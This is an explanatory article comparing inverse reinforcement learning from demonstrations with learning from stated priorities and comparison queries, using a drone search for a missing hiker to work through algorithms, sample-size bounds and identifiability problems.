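# Learning what a person values from stated priorities or from demonstrations, and what each costs in data

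## Reward functions, demonstrations and stated priorities

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer estimates what a person values and then acts on the estimate. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each state or action a number, with higher numbers for those the person values more. Sometimes a programmer can write the rule directly, as in chess, where a win is 1, a loss is −1 and a draw is 0. Most tasks have no such simple rule. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) repeats an older example, that no obvious formula would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The computer then has to learn the rule from the person, who can either show it how to do the task or tell it what matters.

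*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes a search for a missing hiker, based on Ray's work as a volunteer rescuer in Colorado. A 23-year-old backpacker has not come back from the mountains, where there was snow and high wind the day before. Rescuers have found two recent campsites, one in a northern valley and one in a southern valley. One team already has the northern valley, so the drone operator must sweep the southern one quickly, along trails and similar lines on the map. The operator could demonstrate the search by drawing flight paths for the drone to learn from, or state priorities such as "trails first, stay out of the north valley".

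### The reward function and its parts

Researchers usually model a task like this as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices made one after another. A state is the situation at one moment, which here is the cell of a map grid the drone is over. An action is a move the drone can make, such as flying to a neighbouring cell. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, since wind may push the drone off course. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as a flight path, and a policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

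The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, so a trajectory's total reward is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on.

Most of the work on reward learning gives the reward function a simple shape. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as a sum of features, each multiplied by a weight:

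r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ

A feature φ is a measurable property of a state, and its weight w measures how much the person cares about it. In the hiker search, one feature is closeness to a trail, from 1 on the trail down to 0 far from it. Another is 1 inside the north valley and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the operator's weights for these features are 2 and −3.

- A trail cell in the south valley scores 2×1 − 3×0 = 2.
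- A south-valley slope some way off the trail, with closeness 0.4, scores 0.8.
- A trail cell in the north valley scores 2 − 3 = −1.

The learner needs the size of the weights as well as their signs. With γ = 0.9, the drone can choose between two short flights that start and end on south-valley trail cells. Crossing the slope gives 2 + 0.9×0.8 + 0.81×2 = 4.34, and cutting through the north valley gives 2 − 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.72, so the drone takes the slope. If the second weight were −1 instead of −3, the north-valley trail cell would score 1, that route would total 4.52, and the drone would fly through the valley it was supposed to avoid.

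A linear reward function adds features up one at a time, so it cannot express "trails matter, but only where there is no tree cover" unless someone supplies a feature for open trails. A neural network can represent such combinations without that feature, but it has many more parameters to fit. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, mostly uses simple forms because his method tracks probabilities over all the candidate reward functions, which becomes impractical when there are many parameters.

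### What a person can give the learner

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, which are trajectories a person produces to show how a task should be done. It assumes the person acts roughly well according to some reward function and looks for the one that best explains their behaviour.

Demonstrations are one kind of input among several. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, sort six kinds into three groups. Evaluative input judges behaviour, through ratings or comparisons. Instructional input supplies behaviour, through demonstrations or corrections. Descriptive input attaches value to features, either singly or by preferring one set to another. The kinds that matter most for the hiker search look like this:

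| Input | What the operator does | Showing or telling |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Draws or flies a path | Showing |
| Comparison query | Looks at two paths and picks the better one | In between |
| Reference point | Marks a single place to visit or to avoid | Telling |
| Region | Outlines the north valley as off limits | Telling |
| Named or ranked feature | Puts trails first, streams second | Telling |
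| Free language | Types or speaks an instruction | Usually telling |

Stated priorities are direct statements of what matters, such as points, regions, and named or ranked features. A person can express any of these in free language, and can also describe a route. Hunter Ray told the magazine Aerospace America that a rescuer should be able to say to a drone, "Follow the stream up the hill and go south of the farm", which combines a path with a region.

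When a person marks reference points on a map, they state which places matter but not why, so the learner still has to infer the reasons. In Ray's example, an operator marks four places to visit and two to avoid, and software might infer that the operator wants trails far from buildings and clear of trees.

Comparison queries fall between demonstrations and stated priorities because the person chooses between two paths without producing either or explaining the choice. The usual model, which Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) also start from in *Asking Smarter Questions*, assumes the person is more likely, but not certain, to choose the better path. If paths A and B have total rewards R_A and R_B, the chance of choosing A is exp(βR_A) / (exp(βR_A) + exp(βR_B)), where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. For the two flights above, with β = 1, the operator chooses the slope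 route about 83 percent of the time. The learner receives only the choice, so it has to infer whether the trail or the valley was the reason for it.

Merker and colleagues narrow that gap by attaching an explanation to each question. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to compare the two trajectories on only those features. The person's answer is then close to a statement about a single feature.

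### Why demonstrations can be hard to give

A good demonstration, when a person can give one, is rich evidence because it pairs every state along the way with a chosen action. Sometimes people's ordinary behaviour supplies the demonstrations. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million recorded trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Mountain searches have no such archive. Ray and colleagues argue that incidents differ too much for past records to determine where to send the next drone, so someone has to produce the demonstrations on the spot.

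Many robots are hard to steer remotely, especially arms with many joints, and Bıyık lists this among the main reasons that people's demonstrations fall short of what they want. The difficulty matters less for drones. Ray told Aerospace America that most people learn to fly one in three to ten hours. Learning where the drone should be takes longer. Drawing a path on a tablet removes the joystick, but the person still has to know where the drone should be, and a hand-drawn path may not suit how the aircraft flies.

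The size of the search area is a second obstacle. Ray and colleagues used an area of about 39 square kilometres, or roughly 3,900 cells measuring 100 metres on each side. A path of 50 cells crosses little more than 1 percent of them. Ten such paths with no overlap would still leave almost nine in ten cells unvisited, and the learner would have to estimate their value from features alone.

Demonstrations are also limited when the person cannot do the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) point out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that a demonstrator must already know how to produce roughly the best behaviour, so the data have to come from experts and the resulting system rarely performs much better than they do. Their own proposal relies on the assumption that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, someone who could not plan a good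 search of the valley may still recognise one.

A search may also have no single right path. Dozens of routes would cover the south valley about equally well, so the operator's choice of one is partly arbitrary, and IRL cannot distinguish the arbitrary turns from the deliberate ones. More generally, *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2026) states that demonstrations show a robot how to do a task but not what matters in it, and that with little data the learner comes to rely on irrelevant details.

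Even capable demonstrators leave things out, because nobody can attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues give the example of someone teaching a robot to carry a knife across a kitchen, who keeps it well away from the stove but less consistently away from people. Some people also do not want their own behaviour copied. Bıyık cites research suggesting that passengers prefer a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

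The most quoted argument for telling a machine what you want does not depend on any of these difficulties. Leike and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind observed in 2018 that IRL assumes a person acts only to get what they want, even when their actions are a poor way to communicate it. Telling a machine that you would like coffee every morning at 8am is much easier than making yourself coffee at 8am several days in a row while the machine watches. The person can make coffee perfectly well, but demonstrating it is a slow way to convey one fact. Leike and colleagues say this shortcoming motivated cooperative IRL, a 2016 model in which person and machine are partners in a game and the person may choose actions to teach the machine.

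The coffee example makes telling look a little better than it is, because the listener already knows what coffee is and the wish is simple. "Trails first, stay out of the north valley" is nearly as short, but it doesn't specify how large the penalty on the valley should be, and in the worked example the size of that penalty determined where the drone flew.

### What an estimate costs

"Less data" can mean several things. The simplest measure is the number of data points, but even that depends on what counts as a point. A drawn path is one demonstration, yet it may cross 50 cells, and someone could fairly count it as 50 points. An answer to a comparison query settles at most one yes-or-no question. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient because the learner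 is trying to recover a continuous function of many features from binary answers.

Human time is a better common measure. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), a study of video games, adds comparison labels and demonstrations together in hours, counting 750 labels as one hour and demonstrations by their playing time. At that rate a label takes under five seconds, but the study's full schedule of 6,800 labels takes about nine hours, so a method that needs little time per answer can still take a working day.

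The minutes a person spends giving input don't show how tiring the work is. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats effort as a property of each kind of input, which researchers can measure with workload questionnaires or response times. It groups descriptions with demonstrations as the kinds that require the most thought, so describing what one values is not necessarily easier than demonstrating it. Merker and colleagues describe comparison queries as low-effort because the robot generates the behaviour and the person only picks the option they prefer.

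IRL also takes a lot of computation. For each candidate reward function, the learner generally has to work out the best behaviour under it. According to Rawat and Rust, the number of operations in one step of a standard solution method is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. With eight directions and 3,900 cells, that is about 120 million operations per step, unless the solver exploits the fact that a drone can only reach neighbouring cells. Halving the width of the cells multiplies the figure by 16. A search takes even more computation, because a cell is worth little on a second visit, so the state must include a record of where the drone has been.

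Palan and colleagues used demonstrations to make a rough first estimate of the reward function, then refined it with comparison queries. In a user study that Bıyık reports, people rated the robot trained this way as significantly better at the task than one trained by IRL. They also preferred the method, but the researchers found no evidence that it was easier to use.

In Bıyık's simulations, comparison queries involve a trade-off between how much the program learns from each answer and how long learning takes. A program that bases each question on all earlier answers learns the most per question, but it has to solve an optimisation problem before asking the next one. Choosing questions in batches yields somewhat less per answer but reaches a good estimate sooner. The better method depends on whether the person's answers or time is scarcer.

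Every method also relies on knowledge that these measures leave out. Classical IRL, as Arora and Doshi describe it, starts with the full set of states and actions and the transition probabilities. Learning from demonstrations or stated priorities usually requires a list of features too. Ray and colleagues take theirs from public map data. It includes roads, trails, structures, streams, water bodies and tree cover, but not cliffs. In their scenario, concern for the hiker's state of mind gives rescuers a reason to look closely at cliffs, but if the operator said "check the cliffs", the learner would have no cliff feature to weight. Drawing a path along the cliffs would work no better, and might work worse, because the learner would give the weight to whatever listed feature was nearby, perhaps a stream at the bottom. The operator can solve this by outlining the cliffs as a region, which adds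 the missing feature by hand.

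## Theory: what demonstrations reveal and how many are needed

Researchers have worked out in some detail what a learner can infer, and from how many paths, when the feature list is complete and the operator draws sensible paths. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives a standard algorithm, maximum-margin IRL, and a formula for the number of demonstrations needed.

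### Maximum-margin IRL, round by round

With a linear reward function, a path's total reward depends only on its feature totals. The learner gets these by adding up each feature along the path, discounting later cells. Two policies with the same feature totals earn the same reward whatever the weights are. So a learner can do as well as the demonstrator without knowing the weights, as long as it matches the demonstrator's feature totals. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm works towards that match by guessing weights and correcting them:

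1. The learner averages the feature totals of the demonstrations.
2. It picks any policy to start with and computes that policy's feature totals.
3. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy tried so far by the widest margin, holding the overall size of the weights fixed.
4. It solves the planning problem for those weights, which gives a new policy to add to the list.
5. It returns to step 3, and stops once the margin falls below a chosen tolerance.

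To see how this goes, take the two short flights compared earlier, over the slope and through the north valley, and add a third that crosses scrub with no trail near it. With the same discount of 0.9, the feature totals are:

| Flight | Trail total | North-valley total |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | 2.17 | 0 |
| North valley | 2.71 | 0.90 |
| Scrub | 1.81 | 0 |

The operator demonstrates the slope flight, and the learner happens to start with the north-valley flight. The weights that best separate the two are −0.51 for trails and −0.86 for the north valley. Because the demonstrated flight has less trail in it, the learner first guesses that the operator dislikes trails. Under these weights the scrub flight is best, so the learner adds it to the list of flights to compare. In the second round the slope flight has to score higher than both of the others, and weights of 0.71 for trails and −0.71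 for the north valley give the widest margin. The slope flight is now best, which matches the operator's choice, so the learner stops.

The operator's real weights were 2 and −3. The learner has the right signs but the wrong proportions, and nothing prompts it to continue. Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true reward function.

Step 4 takes most of the computing time because it solves a full planning problem every round. Step 3 is a small optimisation with one unknown per feature, and Abbeel and Ng also give a version that replaces it with a few lines of arithmetic. On the 3,900-cell map, with a discount of 0.95, a standard solver needs about 90 passes of 120 million operations each to bring the error in step 4 below 1 percent. That is about 11 billion operations per round, or about 330 billion for the 30 rounds that Abbeel and Ng used in one experiment. A solver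 that considers only neighbouring cells does the same work several hundred times faster.

### How many demonstrations the bound requires

Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner will come close enough to the demonstrator if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is how far the learner's total reward may fall short of the demonstrator's, and δ is the probability of a larger shortfall. Scaling the features and weights keeps every state's score at or below 1, so with a discount of 0.95 no path can total more than 1/(1−0.95) = 20.

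With six features, a permitted shortfall of 2 (a tenth of that maximum) and 95 percent confidence, ε(1−γ) is 0.1 and the formula gives 1,200 × ln(240), or about 6,600 demonstrations. At a minute per path, the operator would need about 110 hours to draw them. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the number to about 26,300. Raising the confidence to 99 percent instead increases it only to about 8,500.

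Nobody collects that many demonstrations for a six-feature problem, and the proof shows why so many aren't needed. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from the truth when only the samples' range is known. Here the range is 0 to 20 for every feature. If the operator's paths differed by at most 2 in each total, the same inequality would require a hundredth as many demonstrations, about 66. The formula also has to hold for every possible set of weights, so it requires accurate totals even for features the operator hardly cares about. It covers the most erratic environments too, whereas one demonstration gives the totals exactly if the drone always goes where the operator steers it and the operator always flies the same path from the same starting point.

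Abbeel and Ng's own experiments needed far fewer demonstrations. On a 128×128 grid with 64 features, where 30 percent of moves did not go as intended, the formula would require about 100,000 demonstrations for the accuracy used above. Their learner approached the expert's performance with only a few. In a driving simulator, they demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds the program could imitate every style. This evidence is weaker than the grid result, because the researchers picked the final policies by inspection and had no true reward function to score them against.

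Some of the pessimism reflects a real need for data, not a loose proof. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) collects lower bounds on the number of demonstrations any method needs in the worst case. For one broad class of problems, that minimum also grows with 1/(ε(1−γ))². It grows with 1/ε² if the demonstrator varies their actions, but only with 1/ε if they always act the same way.

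*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) has since improved the guarantees for demonstrators who usually, but not always, choose the better action. The gap between the demonstrator's behaviour and the learner's shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, instead of 1/√n as in earlier guarantees. Halving the gap now takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. The squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but the measure of that error ignores mistakes that don't change behaviour. A learner can therefore do well by this measure and still have a badly wrong weight on something the demonstrations never tested.

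### Many reward functions fit the same path

If every weight is zero, all paths score the same, so any path at all is a best path. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to show that no amount of behaviour can single out a reward function unless the learner assumes something more. Ruling out the zero reward does not solve the problem, as a small map shows:

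| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North row** | Trail | Trail | Trail |
| **Middle row** | Start | No-fly cell | Finish |
| **South row** | Water | Water | Water |

The operator flies along the north row. They may like trails, with a weight of 1 on trails and 0 on water, or they may avoid water, with a weight of 0 on trails and −1 on water. Both explanations make the northern route better by exactly 2.44 points. Under the usual choice model with β = 1, both therefore predict that the operator takes the northern route 92 percent of the time and makes a mistake the other 8 percent. Even a thousand flights over this map would not help the learner distinguish them. Flights over a map with a trail on one side and grass on the other could, because someone who likes trails would follow the trail and someone who avoids water would have no preference.

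The three flights leave a similar ambiguity. If the learner knew that the trail weight was 2, the slope flight would be consistent with any north-valley weight below −1.2, so penalties of 1.3 and 300 would explain it equally well.

A general method called shaping also produces reward functions that no demonstration can tell apart. It gives each cell an arbitrary bonus. Whenever the drone moves, shaping subtracts the bonus of the cell it leaves from its reward and adds the discounted bonus of the cell it enters. Along any path these changes cancel except for a term for the starting cell, so the best path stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that, when the environment and discount are known, behaviour determines a reward on states and actions only up to shaping, however rich the data.

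A learner can always adopt a rule for choosing among the candidates. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule and bounds the estimate's error. The rule makes the answer unique, but it cannot show whether the operator likes trails or avoids water.

Abbeel and Ng could set all of this aside because it has little effect when the drone only has to repeat the task on the same ground. But search teams usually work in a different place each time, and the problem matters a great deal when the learner has to apply its estimate to new terrain.

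### What maximum-entropy and Bayesian IRL add

Maximum-margin methods require the demonstration to score higher than every alternative by a margin, but as Rawat and Rust point out, real demonstrations are noisy, and the feature list always misses something the expert cared about. Ziebart and colleagues replaced the margin with probabilities. In maximum-entropy IRL, the chance that a person takes a path is proportional to exp(total reward). This extends the comparison-query formula from two paths to all of them. The name comes from their derivation, which takes the maximum-entropy distribution, meaning the one that adds no further preferences, among all those that match the demonstrated feature totals.

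The learner raises the trail weight if the demonstrations contain more trail than the model predicts, and lowers it if they contain less. Each adjustment takes one backward and one forward sweep through the map, so it needs about as much computation as solving a planning problem.

The noise is useful because the operator's occasional lapses show how much they mind each alternative. Suppose the operator makes ten flights and takes the slope six times, the scrub three times and the north valley once. For those proportions, the maximum-entropy weights are 1.9 for trails and −3.1 for the north valley, close to the true 2 and −3. A perfect demonstrator would have flown the slope ten times and revealed only that the valley penalty exceeds 1.2. But the learner has to assume how error-prone the operator is. If it set β at 2 instead of 1, the same ten flights would give weights half the size.

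Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. They described each road with 22 features, trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the rest. Their method matched 78.8 percent of the distance driven, compared with 75.3 percent for a different maximum-margin method and 72.4 percent for predicting the fastest route. The improvement is modest, and much of what taxi drivers value seems to be speed. Ziebart and colleagues also say that the amount of data their method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the amount margin-based methods need grows linearly, which is an advantage when there are many features.

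Bayesian IRL starts with a prior over reward functions and, after each demonstration, shifts probability towards those that make the demonstration likely. On the small map, a learner that began with even odds between "likes trails" and "avoids water" would still have even odds after a thousand flights. Maximum-margin IRL would return one set of weights without indicating that another fitted just as well.

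Most Bayesian versions apply the exponential formula to each action in turn instead of to whole paths, which changes the predictions. If two of three equally good routes share their first road, the whole-path formula gives each route a third of the probability, while the action-by-action formula gives half to the separate route and a quarter to each of the others. On the taxi data, the action-by-action formula matched 77.3 percent of the distance.

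### Choosing what the person demonstrates

Two explanations that can't be told apart on one map might be distinguishable on another. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a person who faces a series of tasks. Each task has its own known reward, and the person also has a reward function that stays the same across tasks, which the learner tries to find.

Suppose first that the learner can design the tasks. In every cell, the person chooses between staying put and moving to a reference cell worth zero, and the learner adds a known bonus for staying. If the person stays, the cell's value plus the bonus must be at least zero, and if they leave, it must be at most zero. By adjusting the bonus, the learner halves the range of possible values with each demonstration. Seven demonstrations locate a value between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however large the map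 is.

Each of these demonstrations shows what the person would do from every cell, so the seven demonstrations on the 3,900-cell map contain about 27,000 separate choices, far more data than their number suggests. A rescue team also has no way to pay an operator a bonus for hovering over a particular slope.

When the learner has no control over the tasks, Amin and colleagues count mistakes instead. The learner keeps track of every set of weights that could still be right and acts on the one at the centre. If the person finds the result too poor, they demonstrate a better one, and the learner discards the sets of weights under which its own choice would have been better. Amin and colleagues prove that the learner makes at most 2d(d+1) × ln(4√d/ε) mistakes for d features. With six features and an error of 0.1 on their scale, that is about 385 mistakes, however many tasks the learner meets.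 No method can guarantee a limit that grows more slowly than d × ln(1/ε). If the person demonstrates single paths instead of complete policies, the limit again grows with 1/ε².

The variety of demonstrations matters more here than their number. If every possible flight in a region crossed the same amount of water, no demonstration there could reveal the weight on water. Rawat and Rust cite a 2022 proof that demonstrations from several environments allow a learned reward to transfer, even when they do not fully identify it, provided that the environments' transition rules are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

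A more practical choice is where each demonstration begins. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024), the learner computes how much a demonstration from each starting cell is expected to reduce its uncertainty, then requests the most informative one. On 6×6 and 7×7 grids, this beat random starting points. A whole path taught the learner more than a single action, but the same number of actions at separate, well-chosen cells taught it more than one path. Paths averaged 8.8 steps, so the better option depends on whether a person takes longer to make nine isolated decisions than to demonstrate one continuous path.

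An older method requests demonstrations from the states where the person's next action is hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues built a grid where this method fails. One cell is a "jail" with no exit, where all actions are equally useless, so the simulated expert acts at random. The method requests demonstrations from the jail forever and learns nothing.

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) follow this up in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* with a method that looks for cells where the learner's current policy may be making a serious error. On the jail grid, it found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. On a 10×10 grid with random rewards, a version that gives more weight to frequently visited cells had no error left after 50 single-action queries.

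They also prove an upper limit on the expected number of queries, the first for active IRL with an imperfect expert. Such guarantees are a poor guide to practice. For a 10×10 grid with four actions, a discount of 0.9 and the reliability reached in the experiment, the formula allows about 1.5 trillion queries. The unweighted method, which the proof covers, did about as well on that grid as an earlier method without a guarantee. The demonstrators were all simulated and followed the assumed choice formula exactly, so learning from a human operator would probably take more than 50 queries.

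### Working with what remains unknown

Often nobody can arrange a more informative situation, and the learner has to act without knowing the exact reward function. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat each piece of input, such as a demonstration or a comparison, as a constraint that rules out some reward functions. The feasible set contains the reward functions that satisfy every constraint. They choose the action whose worst result over the whole set is least bad, whereas most existing methods pick one member of the set arbitrarily and act as if it were the true reward function.

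Suppose the slope flight has shown that the valley penalty is more than 1.2, and the operator is sure it is no more than 10. In a later search, a shortcut through one valley cell is worth 4 points more than the detour before the penalty. If the penalty is 10, taking the shortcut loses 6 points compared with the detour. If the penalty is 1.2, taking the detour loses 2.8 points compared with the shortcut. The drone should take the detour, which limits the loss from not knowing the exact penalty to 2.8 points. That figure helps the team decide whether another demonstration is worth the time.

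Writing out the whole feasible set becomes impractical on large maps. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that no method can learn the set efficiently when there are very many states, even if the reward is linear in known features. They propose instead scoring each candidate reward function by how close to optimal the demonstrator's behaviour would be under it.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes or are still learning

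The same demonstrations can support different reward functions, depending on what the learner assumes about the person. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assumes only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best behaviour. Each demonstrator's behaviour then rules out the reward functions under which they would have fallen short by more than that limit.

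This makes it possible to combine demonstrations from people who know different things. Kim and colleagues tested it on a 20×20 grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and simulated demonstrators who each knew only one. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward function. This gap fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. Maximum-entropy IRL barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it assigns high reward to whatever people do often, and most demonstrators ignored most of the shortcuts. Each demonstrator supplied 100 paths, so the result with twenty used 2,000.

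The method depends on someone stating the limits correctly. Too strict a limit can exclude the true reward function, and too loose a limit excludes almost nothing. When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

A demonstrator may also improve along the way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service watching a user who is still finding out which genres they like. If the service assumes only that the user's average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, it can work out which option is best by copying the user's latest choice. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that it cannot reliably learn how much better that option is than the others. For that, it needs the stronger assumption that the user's choices settle into the exponential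 pattern, as the operator's ten flights did. It can then work out the sizes of the rewards from how often the user makes each choice, once someone fixes the rewards' overall level.

Mistaken beliefs are harder to account for. *Data for IRL*, a forum post on the kinds of data that mislead IRL, describes a person who takes a long route because they have never heard of the shortcut. A learner that assumes they knew about it will infer that something along the long route attracts them. Likewise, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, says that the estimated reward absorbs anything the model leaves out, including the person's beliefs and constraints.

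In the hiker search, for example, the operator avoids the north valley because another team is searching it. If the map has no feature for ground that someone else has covered, the learner can only attribute the choice to the valley's terrain, and it will steer the drone away from similar valleys in the next search.

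## Theory: what a stated priority reveals

An operator who avoids the north valley can say that another team is searching it, and the learner then has no reason to think the terrain is why. But the learner needs a rule that connects statements to reward functions, as the exponential formula connects flights to them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that the same formula can be used for both demonstrations and statements.

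### Every input as a noisy choice

Jeon and colleagues treat each input as a choice of one option, c, from a set of options C:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of exp(β × r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′ in C)

Here r is the person's reward function and β is their reliability, as before. The grounding function ψ maps each option to something that has a reward. It leaves a drawn path unchanged because a path already has a reward. A marked point does not, so the designer has to decide what marking means. The simplest interpretation is that the person wants the drone over that cell.

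Take the operator with weights of 2 for trails and −3 for the north valley, and set β to 1:

| What the operator does | Options and their rewards | Chance of this choice |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrates the slope flight | Slope flight 4.34, scrub flight 3.62, north-valley flight 2.72 | 59% |
| Prefers the slope flight in a comparison | Slope flight 4.34, north-valley flight 2.72 | 83% |
| Marks a south-valley trail cell | South-valley trail cell 2, south-valley slope cell 0.8, north-valley trail cell −1 | 74% |

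As in Bayesian IRL, the learner multiplies each candidate reward function's prior probability by the probability of this choice under that function, then rescales the products to sum to 1.

When an operator compares two flights, the learner knows what the options were, but in a demonstration it has to guess which paths the operator considered. A real map has far too many paths to list, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) notes that the formula therefore doesn't generally apply directly to demonstrations.

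Marked points have implicit option sets too, and guessing the wrong set can badly mislead the learner. Suppose the learner thinks the north-valley weight is equally likely to be 0 or −3, and the operator marks a south-valley trail cell. If the options were the three cells in the table, the chance of that mark is 43 percent with a weight of 0 and 74 percent with −3. One mark raises the learner's probability for −3 from 50 to 63 percent, and five marks raise it to 93 percent. But if the operator never considered the northern cell, because another team had that valley, the options were only the two southern cells. The chance of the mark is then 77 percent under either weight, and the five marks carry no information about the north valley.

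The value of β is also a guess. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), researchers usually fix one value for all of a person's answers. The paper proposes adjusting β so that answers likely to reflect a bias count for less.

### How much one input can reveal

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, which is the amount gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. More generally, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that if a learner builds its reward estimate from a k-bit message, the estimate contains at most k bits of information about the true reward function.

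Most answers give the learner much less than one bit of information. The expected information is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the reward function. Suppose the north-valley weight is equally likely to be −1 or −3. The operator would choose the slope flight over the north-valley flight 46 percent of the time in the first case and 83 percent in the second. The expected information is about 0.12 bits, because either answer is fairly likely under either weight.

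A demonstration can yield more information than a stated priority, up to 1.58 bits for a choice among three flights, but in this example it yields only 0.10 bits. The operator will sometimes fly over the scrub, which does little to distinguish the two penalties. Demonstrations do better when the learner is unsure about many weights at once.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared kinds of input by how much they shrink the set of possible weights, assuming a person who never makes mistakes. With five inputs of each kind, demonstrations shrank the set most. A demonstration implies that each move was at least as good as every alternative at that point, while a comparison rules out only the weights that favour the rejected path. With unlimited data, comparisons shrank the set most.

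The reversal happens because a demonstration shows only which path is best. Picking the best of 100 flights reveals at most 6.6 bits, and a perfect demonstrator adds no information by repeating the task. Comparisons can also rank the bad flights against one another, and a complete ranking of 100 flights holds up to 525 bits. Jeon and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations on 25×25 grids with three features, where demonstrations worked better early on and comparisons worked better later, for fine-tuning. Both studies count the number of inputs rather than the time people spend giving them, which favours demonstrations.

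### Fixing the weights by halving

Amin and colleagues halved the range of a cell's possible values with each demonstration. Each answer to a yes-or-no question about the middle of a weight's range also halves that range, as *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) describes for a single parameter.

Suppose each of six weights lies between −10 and 10, and the learner wants to know each one to within 0.1. Each weight's range has to shrink from 20 to 0.2, a factor of 100, which takes seven halvings at one question each. Six weights therefore take 42 questions, and in general k weights take k × log₂(starting range / final range), rounding the logarithm up. Halving the permitted error again adds only six questions, whereas in Abbeel and Ng's formula, halving the permitted shortfall in reward quadruples the number of demonstrations.

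This result is optimistic because it assumes perfect answers. If the operator gets one answer in ten wrong, the chance of 42 correct answers in a row is about 1 percent. Each mistake makes the learner discard the half of the range that contains the true value. An answer with that error rate carries at most 0.53 bits, so even an ideal method would need about 75 questions.

The noisy-choice formula gives an even more pessimistic estimate, because it assumes people err most on close calls. With β = 1, an operator whose trail weight is 2.1 would answer "is it at least 2?" correctly only 52 percent of the time. The first few questions are therefore easy and informative, but the answers to the last few are almost random.

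The questions also need a shared unit. A rescuer can understand "Is the trail weight at least 2?" only if 2 stands for something familiar, such as two cells of open trail.

### Asking only what affects the decision

A planner rarely needs every weight to within 0.1. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, ask questions of the form "is this reward at least b?" and stop when the remaining uncertainty no longer matters much. Their program keeps a lower and an upper bound for each unknown reward and repeats four steps:

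1. It finds the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, meaning the most that plan could fall short of the best one under any rewards within the bounds.
2. For each state and action, it multiplies the gap between the bounds by how often the plan uses that action in that state.
3. It picks the pair with the largest product and asks whether its reward is at least the midpoint of the gap.
4. It tightens the bound according to the answer, and stops if the worst-case loss is now acceptable.

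The earlier shortcut example shows why this saves questions. The shortcut gained 4 points before a valley penalty of between 1.2 and 10, so the midpoint question is whether the penalty is at least 5.6. If it is, the detour is better and no further question about the penalty can change the plan. If it isn't, the drone can take the shortcut and lose at most 1.6 points compared with the detour. Asking whether the penalty is at least 4 would settle the choice either way, so the midpoint is convenient but not always the best question.

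Regan and Boutilier tested the method on a simulated system that guides a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. The system can wait, give increasingly intrusive prompts or call a caregiver. Twelve unknown numbers set the rewards, including the penalty for each kind of prompt and the reward for finishing. After about 12 questions, the worst-case loss had fallen to 20 percent of its starting level. After about 60, or five per number, the method had found the best plan.

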